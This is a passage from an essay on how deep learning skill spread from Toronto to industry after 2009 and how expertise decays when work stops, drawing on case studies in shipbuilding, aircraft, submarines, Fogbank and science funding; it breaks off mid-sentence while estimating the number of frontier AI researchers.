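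When the students presented their results at the NIPS speech workshop in December 2009, some of the audience doubted that the results would hold up on realistic speech. Li Deng of Microsoft reviewed their paper and didn't "believe a word", according to *Acoustic Modeling and Deep Learning*, a talk by the Google engineer Vanhoucke (2013). Deng asked for tables showing which sounds their program mistook for which others. Microsoft then invited both students to spend time at its laboratory in Redmond.

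Microsoft had many speech engineers, but few had recently worked with neural networks. Deng (2016) writes in *Deep learning* that most speech researchers who understood the obstacles of the 1990s had moved to other models. Vanhoucke's talk lists six lines of neural network research on speech from 1989 to 2000, but only a question mark for the following decade. The question mark is unfair to ICSI, but it is probably how the period looked to people at Google.

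Dahl arrived in June 2010. Dong Yu, who worked with him, said in an interview for *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011) that Dahl had "strong experience in training DNNs" (deep neural networks). Microsoft's staff supplied the expertise he lacked. Earlier deep networks had identified whole speech sounds, of which English has a few dozen. Yu proposed that the network instead identify the thousands of smaller fragments that Microsoft's recognisers already used. Deng says this took knowledge of both neural networks and large recognisers, and "industry know-how" about keeping such a big system fast.

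After Yu gave a talk at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in October 2010, Frank Seide, a speech researcher there, joined the project. His team adapted the training program to handle far more data. A training run took about 20 days, and Seide tested the latest version every few hours. *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012) reports that by June 2012, two years after Dahl's arrival, Microsoft was using the method in a service that indexes audio and video.

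Google's version began with Navdeep Jaitly, another of Hinton's students, who interned there for three months in the summer of 2011. Vanhoucke estimates that their experiment would have taken a year without graphics chips. Google put a deep network into voice search on Android phones in the summer of 2012. Mohamed had meanwhile worked with IBM. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the new method, and its eleven authors came from Toronto and the three companies that had hosted Toronto's students.

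### Did companies need the visitors?

This looks much like Collins's laser study, in which the know-how arrived with a person. Seide's case fits even though he learned from Yu rather than Dahl, because Yu had built a working system himself, unlike the go-betweens in Collins's study who failed to pass on the know-how.

Collins's study was convincing because it recorded groups that tried to work from documents alone and failed, though nobody seems to have recorded a speech group doing so. Microsoft, Google and IBM also had more data and computers than almost anyone else, so they would probably have been early adopters anyway. According to Deng, all the major speech groups published similar findings soon after Microsoft did. Toronto had only a few students to send, so many of those groups must have managed with papers and their own experience. The students' visits probably saved the companies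 a year or so, partly because a student could show sceptics a working system.

The skill was also getting easier to acquire. Deng reports that the more data a speech network was trained on, the less carefully its starting weights had to be set. By June 2013 Vanhoucke could fit a good recipe on two slides, with four to ten layers of 1,000 to 3,000 neurons, the simple activation function y = max(0, x), and fewer than 256 examples for each correction to the weights. He also pointed his audience to Kaldi, a free speech recognition toolkit, under the heading "Speech Research is Accessible Again".

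Some older expertise lost its value at the same time. Speech engineers had spent years on tricks to make up for the flaws in previous models. Vanhoucke's list of these tricks included the subject of his own thesis, which he marked with a "sigh".

### Buying laboratories

Companies soon wanted to employ the specialists permanently, not just as summer interns. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever founded DNNresearch in 2012, and Google bought it in March 2013, when it had three people and no product. Google did not disclose the price, which later reports put at $44 million. The two students moved to Google, and Hinton divided his time between Google and the university, according to Engadget's *Google acquires neural network startup that may help it hone speech recognition* (2013).

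Hinton told The Varsity (2013), a Toronto student newspaper, that he and his students could work on whatever they liked at Google and publish whenever they liked. He had just joined the company and was unlikely to criticise it, but its researchers did publish a great deal in the following years. Their knowledge therefore kept reaching outsiders, as it might not have if Google had been as secretive as the laser builders.

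In January 2014 Google reportedly paid more than $400 million for DeepMind, a London company with about 50 employees and no product on the market. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) describes the aim as adding skilled experts. Bengio estimated that about a dozen of the employees were deep learning experts, which would work out to about $33 million each if Google had been buying only them. But it was also buying skill in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and a team that already worked well together, which is worth more than the same people hired separately.

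### Fifty experts, or seventy at Microsoft alone

In the same article, Bengio estimated that the world had only about 50 deep learning experts, many of them still graduate students. The article doesn't define an expert. That week, Microsoft alone reported more than 50. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said the company had gone from four full-time deep learning experts to 70 in three years, according to Businessweek's *The Race to Buy the Human Brains Behind Deep Learning Machines* (2014).

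Presumably Lee was counting everyone who worked on deep learning full time, while Bengio was counting only those capable of original research. Bengio may also have been thinking mainly of people he knew, since his figure is close to the number who attended that year's CIFAR summer school, about 40. The real number of research experts could easily have been two or three times higher. But even 150 would have been very few for a method that several of the world's richest companies wanted at the same time.

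The shortage dated from the winter. Bengio told the Canadian business channel BNN (2017) that it had been hard to attract students a decade earlier. Anyone with ten years' experience in 2014 had started in 2004, when neural networks looked like a poor career choice.

Pay rose accordingly. Lee said a top deep learning expert cost about as much in 2013 as a top quarterback prospect in American football. Bengio said he stayed at his university because he didn't think earning ten times more would make him happier. DeepMind's staff costs were $138 million in 2016, or $345,000 for each of its 400 employees, according to an article on the website of the recruitment firm Boyden. If the company grew during the year, the average for a full year's work was higher.

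Lee's remark that Microsoft would have had more experts "if the talent was there to be had" is better evidence of scarcity than high pay, because it implies that the company couldn't fill its posts even at those salaries. A company with enormous advertising revenue may pay a lot for a small improvement even when experts aren't scarce. Pay is also a poor guide to the number of experts. It was still very high in 2017, when far more people had the skill, because demand had grown too.

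The hiring could have damaged the training of successors. The Economist reported that Uber recruited 40 of the 140 staff of a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015. When a colleague asked Bengio for students who might want a research post, he said he couldn't "even hold on to them before they graduate", according to Fortune. But companies were also giving universities money to train more people. Bengio planned to increase his group from four graduate students to 15 in 2014. A laboratory whose students leave early can still train many practitioners, though it may produce fewer future professors.

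### Learning without meeting a specialist

Personal teaching alone could not have produced a large profession so quickly. If each of Bengio's 50 experts had taught three people a year from the start of 2014, and their pupils had taught nobody, 650 people would have had the skill after four years. One Stanford course on neural networks for images had 750 students in 2017. Pupils did teach others, but many people also learned from specialists they never met.

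Online courses helped from the beginning. In the autumn of 2011, about 100,000 people signed up for Andrew Ng's free course on machine learning, and about 13,000 finished it. Neural networks were only one of its topics, but students had to write backpropagation for a small network that recognized digits. They checked their gradients by changing each weight slightly and measuring the effect, as Simard and colleagues had advised in 2003. A program then marked their work, so beginners could find out straight away if their code had a bug.

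Hinton taught an online course on neural networks in 2012. One lecture introduced RMSProp, a training rule that adjusts the step for each weight separately. With g as the gradient for a weight, the program keeps a running average of its square:

v ← 0.9v + 0.1g², then w ← w − ηg/√v

If one weight's gradient is steadily 100 times larger than another's, dividing by √v cancels the difference, and both weights move by about η each step. This automatically handles many of the scaling problems that *Efficient Backprop* taught readers to fix by hand. Hinton never wrote the rule up as an article, so researchers cited his lecture slides. In the 1990s a trick like this would probably have stayed within a few laboratories for years.

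Free software spread the skill further. Caffe, a program for training convolutional networks, came out of Berkeley in late 2013. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch early in 2017. PyTorch grew out of Torch. Ronan Collobert, who later worked at NEC, had helped start Torch in 2002, and LeCun's students in New York also developed it. People who had kept working on neural networks during the winter therefore wrote the tools that newcomers learned on.

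Some of these tools made old skills unnecessary. In 2015 two Google researchers published batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. For each neuron, the program takes the mean m and standard deviation s of its input over a batch of examples, and replaces each input x with

(x − m)/s

The network can then learn a new scale and offset if they help. Batch normalisation resets the variance of the signal to 1 at every layer, so even starting weights as bad as those in the earlier ten-layer example do little harm. Users add it with one line of code and may never learn why starting weights used to matter. They benefit from the expertise without having it, which works well until they meet a problem the software doesn't handle.

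Caffe's users could also download networks that others had already trained. Suppose a botanist wants to sort photographs of ten kinds of flower. She takes a trained copy of AlexNet, whose last layer receives 4,096 signals, and replaces that layer with ten new neurons. She has 40,960 weights and ten biases to train, less than 0.1% of the network's 60 million parameters. Because the remaining layers can already detect edges and textures, she can get useful results with a few hundred photographs and avoid the hardest part of the training.

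Companies used the same materials to retrain their own staff. By 2017 Google and Facebook were running deep learning classes for their engineers. Most of Microsoft's increase from four experts to 70 probably also came from people switching fields, because so few trained specialists were available to hire.

### How fast the profession grew

The CIFAR summer school had about 40 participants in 2014, according to Hemmadi, and more than 250 in 2018, according to Bawagan. If a number grows steadily from N₁ to N₂ over t months, it doubles every

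T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

months. For the school, that is 48 × 0.693 / ln(6.25), or about 18 months. The same formula gives quite different results elsewhere:

| What grew | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR summer school | about 40 (2014) | over 250 (2018) | 18 months |
| NIPS attendance | about 2,500 (2014) | about 8,000 (2017) | 21 months |
| Stanford course on neural networks for images | 150 (2015) | 750 (2017) | 10 months |
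| Deep learning experts at Microsoft, by Lee's count | 4 (about 2011) | 70 (early 2014) | 9 months |

The school's growth reflects its organisers' plans more than the growth of the field. Attendance rose only from 28 in 2005 to about 40 in 2014, even though AlexNet had by then set off a rush of interest. In 2018 about 1,200 people applied, and only about one in five got a place. That year's school also covered reinforcement learning, which brought in a wider group. In 2024 the school had about 190 students, about a quarter fewer than in 2018, although the field had grown enormously in between.

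NIPS attendance is a better series because, until 2018, most people who wanted to attend could register. In 2018 tickets sold out in under twelve minutes and only about 8,500 people attended, so the table stops at 2017. The conference covers all of machine learning, and not everyone there was a researcher. Financial Advisor describes one of the big AI conferences as a "recruiting frenzy", with technology companies, banks and hedge funds competing for attendees. But most engineers who train networks never go to a research conference. The number of active researchers probably doubled roughly every two years, and the number of practitioners probably grew faster.

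Estimates of the whole profession are much weaker. *How To Beat Google and Facebook In The War For AI Talent* (Yao, 2017) reports that the founder of Element AI, a Montreal company, put the number of people able to do state-of-the-art AI research and engineering at fewer than 10,000. This estimate uses a looser definition of an expert than Bengio's 50, since it covers all of AI and includes engineers, so comparing the two would exaggerate the field's growth, implying a doubling every six months. Axios' *AI talent is not monopolized quite yet* describes a study by the start-up Diffbot that found the field more crowded than people had thought.

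### Training a practitioner and training a research leader

By 2017, a good programmer who knew some calculus could probably become useful within a year. A university course took about ten weeks, and some months of practice on real data would follow. Nobody seems to have measured this carefully, but the early cases suggest that people could learn quickly even without such courses. Dahl and Mohamed began working together on speech in 2009, and Microsoft was relying on Dahl's experience the next year, though he had the advantage of studying in Hinton's laboratory. Jaitly and his Google colleagues needed three months to get a deep network working on voice search.

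It took much longer to produce someone who could lead research. Hugo Larochelle, Graham Taylor and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were all doctoral students in 2005. Larochelle and Taylor got their first professorships in 2011 and 2012, and Salakhutdinov became Apple's director of AI research in 2016. Some people were faster. Kyunghyun Cho was an isolated student in Finland in the early 2010s and a professor at New York University by 2015. Sarath Chandar first attended the summer school in 2016 and was recruiting there for his own new laboratory in 2019. All of these people succeeded, so they were probably quicker than average. Five to ten years from the start of a doctorate seems a reasonable estimate.

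The difference comes mainly from how often each gets feedback. A practitioner who adapts a known method to new photographs may learn within hours whether she chose well, and she can try again the same day. A research leader chooses problems that may have no solution, and finding out can take a year or more. A doctoral student might finish only three or four such projects. Software and courses contain methods that already work, so they help her much less with judging unfinished ideas. She learns that mostly by watching a supervisor and by being wrong herself. To lead research, she also needs a reputation to attract students and funding.

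Demand could therefore multiply the number of practitioners within two or three years, but not the number of research leaders. Anyone with ten years' experience of deep networks in 2018 had started by 2008, and nearly all such people had come from the small groups that kept working through the winter.

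## What happens to skill in other fields when work stops

Some groups kept training neural networks throughout the winter, so the field's history can't show how fast the skill would have faded if everyone had stopped at once. Shipyards, aircraft factories and weapons plants have actually stopped work, and economists and auditors have measured some of what they lost. A lot of that work involved shaping metal by hand, so not all of the findings apply to a field whose product is mostly code.

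### A formula for forgetting

Factories usually need less labour per unit the more they have made. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed this in aircraft production, and engineers came to expect that labour per plane would fall by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. This rule gives a plane from ten years ago the same weight as one from last month. Economists who doubted that added a leak:

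E(t) = (1 − d)E(t−1) + q(t−1)

E is the factory's accumulated experience, counted in units of output. Each month the factory adds q units and loses a share d of its existing experience. If work stops, q is zero, and the experience left after t months is E(t) = (1 − d)ᵗE(0). Half of it is gone after ln 2 / −ln(1 − d) months, which is about 17 months at a loss of 4% a month and about 2.4 months at 25%.

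This loss also limits how much experience steady work can build. Experience (E) stops growing once the monthly loss equals the monthly output, at E = q/d, where q is monthly output and d is the fraction of experience lost each month. With a monthly loss of 4%, a factory that builds two planes a month can never have more than 50 planes' worth of experience, even after it has built 500. With a monthly loss of 25%, the limit is eight planes' worth.

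The formula uses the same d for every cause of loss, whether a welder resigns, a fitter forgets a step, or nobody follows a routine for a year. Benkard points out in *Learning and Forgetting* that a company can lose knowledge even if none of its workers forget anything.

### Ships and airliners

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, applied the formula to Liberty ships, cargo ships that American yards built to a standard design during the Second World War. Hidalgo, quoted in the newsletter article *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate of the loss at 15 to 25% a month. At the higher rate, 3% of a yard's experience would survive a year without work.

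So much forgetting is hard to believe of people who had been welding for two years. Wartime yards had high turnover, which may explain part of the loss. The formula can also count other problems as forgetting, since a yard that switches to an unfamiliar type of ship will slow down even if its workers remember everything.

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Peter Thompson went back to the original records in the US National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were building. He found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's rate as 3 to 6% a month and says a yard would therefore lose half its knowledge in about a year, which is right only for the top of that range. The learning may have been overstated too, since Thompson had found in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders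 Learn?* (2001) that the yards achieved some of their gains in speed by lowering quality.

Benkard found a clearer case in the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-bodied airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and gave him the labour hours for nearly every one. By plane 112, in the fifth year, labour had fallen to 226,000 hours per plane, about a sixth of what the first took, but then it began to rise. Air travel was in recession, and Lockheed's output had dropped; over the whole production run, it ranged from 42 planes a year to four. Even after orders recovered, hours per plane kept rising to a second peak at plane 181, in March 1980.

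A learning curve without forgetting can't produce that rise. When Benkard allowed experience to decay, the model's squared errors fell from 12.9 to 2.9, and his preferred estimate was that 4% of experience was lost each month. By the formula, Lockheed could sustain at most about 88 planes' worth of experience at its highest rate of output, and only eight at its lowest. His estimates of how labour depends on experience imply that a year without production would raise the labour needed for the next plane by about 36%.

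He attributes the loss mainly to changes in who did which job. Lockheed could rarely rehire the people it had laid off. Its union contract also let senior workers take junior workers' jobs in a layoff and gave existing staff first claim on vacancies. Filling one job could therefore move as many as ten people into work they had to learn again.

| Monthly loss | Half gone after | Left after a year | Where the rate comes from |
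|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 months | 3% | Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues (high) |
| 15% | 4.3 months | 14% | Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues (low) |
| 6% | 11 months | 48% | Liberty ships, Thompson by Hidalgo's account (high) |
| 4% | 17 months | 61% | L-1011, Benkard |
| 3% | 23 months | 69% | Liberty ships, Thompson by Hidalgo's account (low) |
| 0% | never | 100% | Liberty ships, the possibility Thompson leaves open |

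Even the airliner result is in dispute. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at Lockheed's rival McDonnell Douglas and knew what had slowed its assembly line. Parts ran short, workers went on strike, and airlines with grounded planes asked for parts from unfinished ones. Once the three economists included such disruptions, they could explain the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 airliner without organisational forgetting, and they found that forgetting played a much smaller role at Lockheed. But they had no figures on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a substitute.

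Costs rose only slightly around each strike at the two companies and soon returned to normal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people come back after a strike, and managers who fill in on the line stay in practice. Benkard was describing layoffs, after which different people do the work. Even if his rate applied to a three-month strike, it would raise the labour needed by only about 8%, which could be hard to notice.

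Ambulance company records follow individual workers, so they allow a more direct comparison between individual forgetting and turnover. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet found that both hurt the companies' performance, and that turnover did twice as much damage as individual forgetting.

The rate of 4% a month doesn't fit neural networks, because the formula leaves out written knowledge. After a 17-year stoppage, it would leave about 0.02% of the original experience, yet Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network from an old article with little trouble. Output is also a poor measure of practice in software, because a program can be copied without the labour that each new airliner requires. Benkard doubted that forgetting matters in every industry. He noted that the industries where economists had documented it by then, ships, aircraft and service franchises,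 all depend on a lot of labour, individual learning and a high turnover of staff. Of these, training very large networks involves individual learning and often high turnover. The finding about ambulances probably carries over best, because losing the only expert on some fault causes the same problem for an ambulance team as for a team of programmers.

When Lockheed introduced a shorter L-1011 in 1978, the same people built it in the same plants, but Benkard found that only about 70% of their experience with the older version carried over. The first of the new planes took about 25% more labour than another of the old kind would have. Researchers who moved from neural networks to support vector machines presumably also kept some of their skill, though nobody has estimated how much.

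### British submarines

Designing a nuclear submarine resembles writing software more than building one does, because designers produce drawings, calculations and computer models. Most of the design work for Britain's Vanguard class took place in the 1980s, and the government did not sign a contract for the next class, the Astute, until March 1997. By then the yard at Barrow-in-Furness, where Britain builds its nuclear submarines, had cut its workforce by more than half, and many experienced designers had left or retired.

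The third volume of *Learning from Experience*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Schank and colleagues, 2011), describes what followed. The Ministry of Defence had traditionally led the design of its own submarines. For the Astute, it handed that responsibility to the prime contractor, GEC-Marconi, an electronics company that had bought the yard only in 1995. The ministry had also cut its own technical staff, so fewer people there could tell whether the contractor was in trouble. The designers were moving to three-dimensional design software at the same time, and found this much harder than expected. Drawings came late, and builders had to start before the design was mature.

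The first boat should have entered service in 2005. By 2003 the programme was so far behind that the ministry agreed to pay about £430 million more, and BAE Systems, which had taken over GEC-Marconi's defence business, covered another £250 million. The ministry and BAE also brought in Electric Boat, an American company that had designed submarines for the US Navy throughout the 1990s. Its staff helped with the design software and planning the work, and one of them later ran the project at Barrow. HMS Astute entered service in August 2010. By then the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, had estimated that the first three boats were 57 months behind schedule and £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget.

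RAND's main advice was to avoid such gaps by keeping a core of designers at work between classes, and to keep enough expertise in the ministry for it to be a competent customer. This is sensible, but we can't tell from this case how much of the delay came from lost skill. An inexperienced prime contractor, new software and a contract that both sides had priced too low would have caused trouble even if every Vanguard designer had stayed. No other yard had the same contract without a gap, so there is also nothing to compare Barrow with. Perhaps the clearest sign that skill was short is that, to fix the problem, the two sides paid for the time of people who had recently designed a submarine.

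Britain could get that help because an ally had kept practising. A country that stopped alone could recover this way, but if every country stopped, none would be able to help the others. The same is true of programming. Programmers get feedback much faster than submarine designers, though, because they can run their work the same afternoon, while a designer may wait ten years to see the boat at sea. Most software teams should therefore recover much sooner than Barrow did, but teams that train the largest networks get few attempts and might take longer.

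### Fogbank

The United States once lost the ability to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it had produced for over a decade for use in some of its nuclear warheads. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until 1989 and later closed. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, began planning to refurbish an old type of warhead and found that it would need more Fogbank. It had few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it had retired or left.

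The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration had expected Fogbank to be difficult and had planned how to reduce the risk, but did not carry out the plan effectively. Problems with the material cost $69 million and delayed the refurbished warheads by at least a year. Production finally succeeded in 2008.

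*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains why following the old records was not enough. The engineers reconstructed the process from what they could find and built a new plant, but the material did not reliably come out right. After a long investigation, they found that the original process had depended on a quirk of its raw materials, which modern practice had removed as an improvement. The original workers had never known that the quirk mattered, so they could not have written it down or told anyone who asked.

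This is a purer example of Collins's unrecognised know-how than his laser example, where a visitor could at least see the metal frame. Keeping the old staff might not have helped the new plant much either. If the old plant had kept running with the same suppliers, it would have preserved the quirk without anyone needing to understand it.

Programs have an advantage over chemical processes because a copy of a program includes its quirks. If an author typed a strange constant in 1998 and has since forgotten why, the program will still work in 2026, as long as somebody has kept the file and can run it. But a network may also depend on things outside the program, such as how somebody cleaned the training data by hand, or an old software library that rounds numbers in a particular way. A newcomer who replaces these with something tidier may get worse results for no visible reason. Most such faults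 would take her weeks to fix, since she can change one thing at a time and test it easily. Eight years is far too pessimistic a forecast for most code, and much of that period went on planning and building a plant.

### Could people uninvent a technology?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that people could partly uninvent the bomb, drawing first on interviews with American weapons designers. The designers relied heavily on computer simulations, but these could not preserve their skill on their own, because the programs of the time simplified the physics and users had to judge which results to believe. A novice could run the same program, get a wrong answer and have no reason to doubt it. New designers learned this judgement over years by working with older ones and comparing predictions with test results.

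MacKenzie and Spinardi also argue that if a bomb were easy to copy from information, later programmes should have been much faster than the first. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union took four years from the summer of 1945, even though it had a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow. Britain had sent some of its own scientists to Los Alamos, but it needed almost six years from its decision to build a bomb, in January 1947, to its first test. They conclude that each country partly had to reinvent the weapon.

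These dates are weaker evidence than they appear. Both countries spent much of the time producing the nuclear material, and their programmes may have been slow simply because neither had as much money or industry to spare as the wartime United States.

Later builders also know that the thing can be done. The first group has to wonder whether an obstacle is a fault in its work or a law of nature, and it may give up on a problem it could have solved. Later builders can rule out the law of nature and keep going. MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim still holds if "uninvented" means only that the work would be slow, expensive and uncertain in detail, which is roughly how they meant it, but not if it means a return to the state before the invention. Computers and general engineering also improve in the meantime, so a rediscovery could cost less than the original.

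The objection is especially strong for neural networks. Widrow's group gave up on training two layers in the 1960s without knowing whether a good rule existed, whereas anyone who has used a modern network knows that one does. The ability to use a network would also be very hard to lose, because people can go on running it after its makers have left, as banks did with the cheque readers. The kind of judgement the weapons designers had, about which results to trust and which approach to try next, would be easier to lose. But a programmer can check a network against real data, while weapons designers had to wait for a nuclear test, and the United States held none after 1992.

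### Scientists and bombed buildings

Factories and weapons plants are only a rough guide to research, because researchers don't repeat the same task 250 times. Fabian Waldinger found a better comparison in German and Austrian universities, which lost both people and buildings within a dozen years. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or politically unwelcome, including about 15% of those in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Some departments lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody. Allied bombing then destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others. The departments that escaped are a fair comparison for those that were hit, because neither the government nor the bomber crews chose their targets by how promising a department's research was.

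Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, measured how much each department published in leading journals. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between departments. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. The damage from bombing faded as universities rebuilt, but departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost half a century after the dismissals. Losing the most eminent scientists did particular harm, apparently because their departments then hired weaker ones.

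That last mechanism is different from forgetting, since by 1975 no chemistry department was still struggling with a technique that a colleague had taken into exile in 1933. Good scientists attract other good scientists and train good students, so a department that loses them may not recover. In a separate study of mathematicians, Waldinger found that doctoral students whose departments lost their best professors had worse careers. But in *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found no sign that losing colleagues made the professors who stayed in Germany less productive, so the losses seem to have mainly harmed scientists who were still in training.

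Of these findings, Waldinger's seem the most likely to carry over to code. Mathematicians, like programmers, produce text that anybody can copy, and German libraries still had the journals. His comparison of people with buildings is less reliable, because 10% of a department's professors is not equivalent to 10% of its buildings, in price or otherwise. Mathematicians in the 1940s also needed little more than a desk, while people who train large networks need vast numbers of chips.

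His results are about departments, but other countries gained much of what Germany lost. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that American patenting rose by about 31% in the chemical fields of the German Jewish émigrés, compared with fields in which other German chemists worked. Much of the increase came from Americans who were new to these fields. The emigration was a catastrophe for the German departments and for many of the people involved, but the skill survived in chemistry as a whole and in some respects spread. Figures from one university or one country can therefore be badly misleading about whether a field has lost its expertise.

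### A month without a grant

Few researchers will face anything like 1933, but many have had a grant arrive late. In the United States, a biomedical laboratory often depends on one main grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which it must renew every few years. Sometimes the renewal comes through after the old grant has run out. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham et al., 2024) linked university payrolls to tax and census records to see what happened to the staff. It compared laboratories whose funding had lapsed for more than 30 days with those whose renewals came on time.

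In laboratories with only one such grant, an interruption made workers about 3 percentage points, or 40%, more likely to have no job in the United States. About half of the additional people without a US job appeared to have left the country for good, and they became about 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. Postdoctoral researchers and graduate students were among the worst affected.

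In these cases the money eventually arrived and the laboratory survived, but the short gap still did permanent damage. The gap mostly drove out people who would have led laboratories ten or twenty years later, because a postdoc with rent to pay can't wait out a bad quarter the way a tenured professor can.

Outright rejection has had more mixed effects. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared young scientists whose NIH applications had narrowly failed with others, almost equally good on paper, whose applications had narrowly succeeded. Those who failed were more than 10% more likely to leave the NIH system altogether, but those who persisted later wrote more highly cited articles than the narrow winners did. This may be partly because the weakest of the unsuccessful group left, which raised the average for the rest, though the researchers tested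 for this and thought it could not explain the whole difference. A hard period may strengthen the people who remain, as neural network researchers like to say of their own winter.

The finding about interruptions should also apply to research on code, because a missed salary has the same effect whatever the laboratory produces. But programmers are likely to respond differently from biologists. A specialist in mouse genetics may find no employer outside research who wants her exact skill, while a programmer can usually find several. The programmer might leave sooner, for better pay, and keep using much of what she knows. Interruptions would therefore tend to cause skills to be lost in biology but dispersed among other employers in computing.

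### Programmers after the dot-com bust

One group studied in this literature wrote code for a living. In the late 1990s investors poured money into internet and telecommunications companies, and the boom began to collapse in 2000. Hombert and Matray (2019), in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, followed skilled French workers who took their first jobs in the technology sector during the boom. These workers started on wages about 5% higher than similar workers who began in other sectors, but fifteen years later they earned about 6% less.

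Hombert and Matray attribute most of the gap to obsolescence rather than to layoffs in the crash. Technology was changing quickly, so what a programmer had learned in 1999 was soon worth less, even if she had kept her job and stayed in practice. Wages are an imperfect measure of skill, and a boom may also draw in people who are less suited to the work in ways that don't show up in the data. Still, the comparison was with people of similar education who entered the labour market at the same time.

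This finding is directly about code, but it is easy to misapply. Skills become obsolete because a field keeps moving. If progress stopped, a programmer's knowledge would go out of date more slowly, since nobody would be replacing the methods she knew. She would still forget them if she left for another job, but the evidence on French engineers in 1999 doesn't show how fast. Speech engineers' old techniques became useless after 2010 because the field progressed, and in a lull those techniques would have kept their value.

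The bust may have done more harm to the supply of new people. Jay Vegso of the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computer science departments, reported in 2005 that the share of new American students planning to major in computer science had fallen by more than 60% between 2000 and 2004. Some of the students who stayed away would have come only for the money and made poor programmers. The number of bachelor's degrees in computing awarded each year in the United States also fell, from about 59,000 in 2004 to about 38,000 in 2009, although employment in software had recovered long before 2009. An 18-year-old who chose another subject in 2002 because of the headlines would have graduated in 2006, when companies were hiring again.

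## Whether a plateau would keep or scatter today's AI researchers

Programmers who lost their jobs after 2000 could stay in practice on a home computer, but the people who train the largest AI models can't, because one training run takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. How a downturn would affect them depends partly on how many there are, who employs them and who owns the chips.

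Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) made one of the few recent attempts to count today's AI researchers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. To estimate how many researchers inspectors would have to track, they added up the contributors that six developers had named for their models. OpenAI listed 470 for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and Meta 559 for Llama 3. The Chinese lists were shorter, with 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. The six lists total 2,708 people. Scher and colleagues raised their estimate to about 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough detail to count their researchers.

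This figure is rough because some of the lists date from 2024 and companies differ in whom they credit. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, a summary of a podcast interview with the head of pretraining (in the modern sense) at Google DeepMind, gives only 200 researchers for a later Gemini model. The summary misspells his name, so its number may also be unreliable, but the gap between 200 and 1,135 shows how much the count depends on who is considered a builder.

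The companies are also larger. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, citing the Financial Times. Many of the new employees were to work in sales and product development, so the planned headcount is a poor measure of how many people can train a model.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
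|---|---|---|
| People whom David Luan would trust to develop a leading model with a huge computing budget | under 150 | his own judgement in 2025 |
| People critical to developing the leading models | hundreds | common belief, according to Scher and colleagues |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | about 5,000 | contributor lists, rounded up |
| Attendees of the top AI conferences | about 70,000 | estimate given by Scher and colleagues |
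| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions or tens of millions | course enrolments and software accounts |

Luan ran Amazon's research laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He had earlier been a research leader at OpenAI, where he worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Heath in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*. He knows the work first-hand, but he was estimating how many people he would trust with the money, and more people than that could probably do the job. People with a rare skill also tend to benefit when others think it is rare. His estimate, like Bengio's 2014 figure of 50 experts, is best read as one insider's idea of the inner circle.

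American companies employed 2,164 of the 2,708 named contributors and Chinese companies employed the other 544, a ratio of about four to one. These counts are not by nationality, and the Chinese lists may be shorter partly because of different customs for listing contributors. Still, the Chinese lists suggest that a team of fewer than 200 people can build a model close to the best.

Such teams have become fairly common. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposed agreement cites an estimate that, by 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations, such as multiplications). The first was GPT-4, in 2023. There must be fewer than 30 teams, because the large companies have trained several models each, but there are more than the five laboratories that one researcher remembered from the winter.

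Universities have most of the teachers and students but little of the equipment. MIRI gives 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run program might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10²⁵ operations on such a cluster would take

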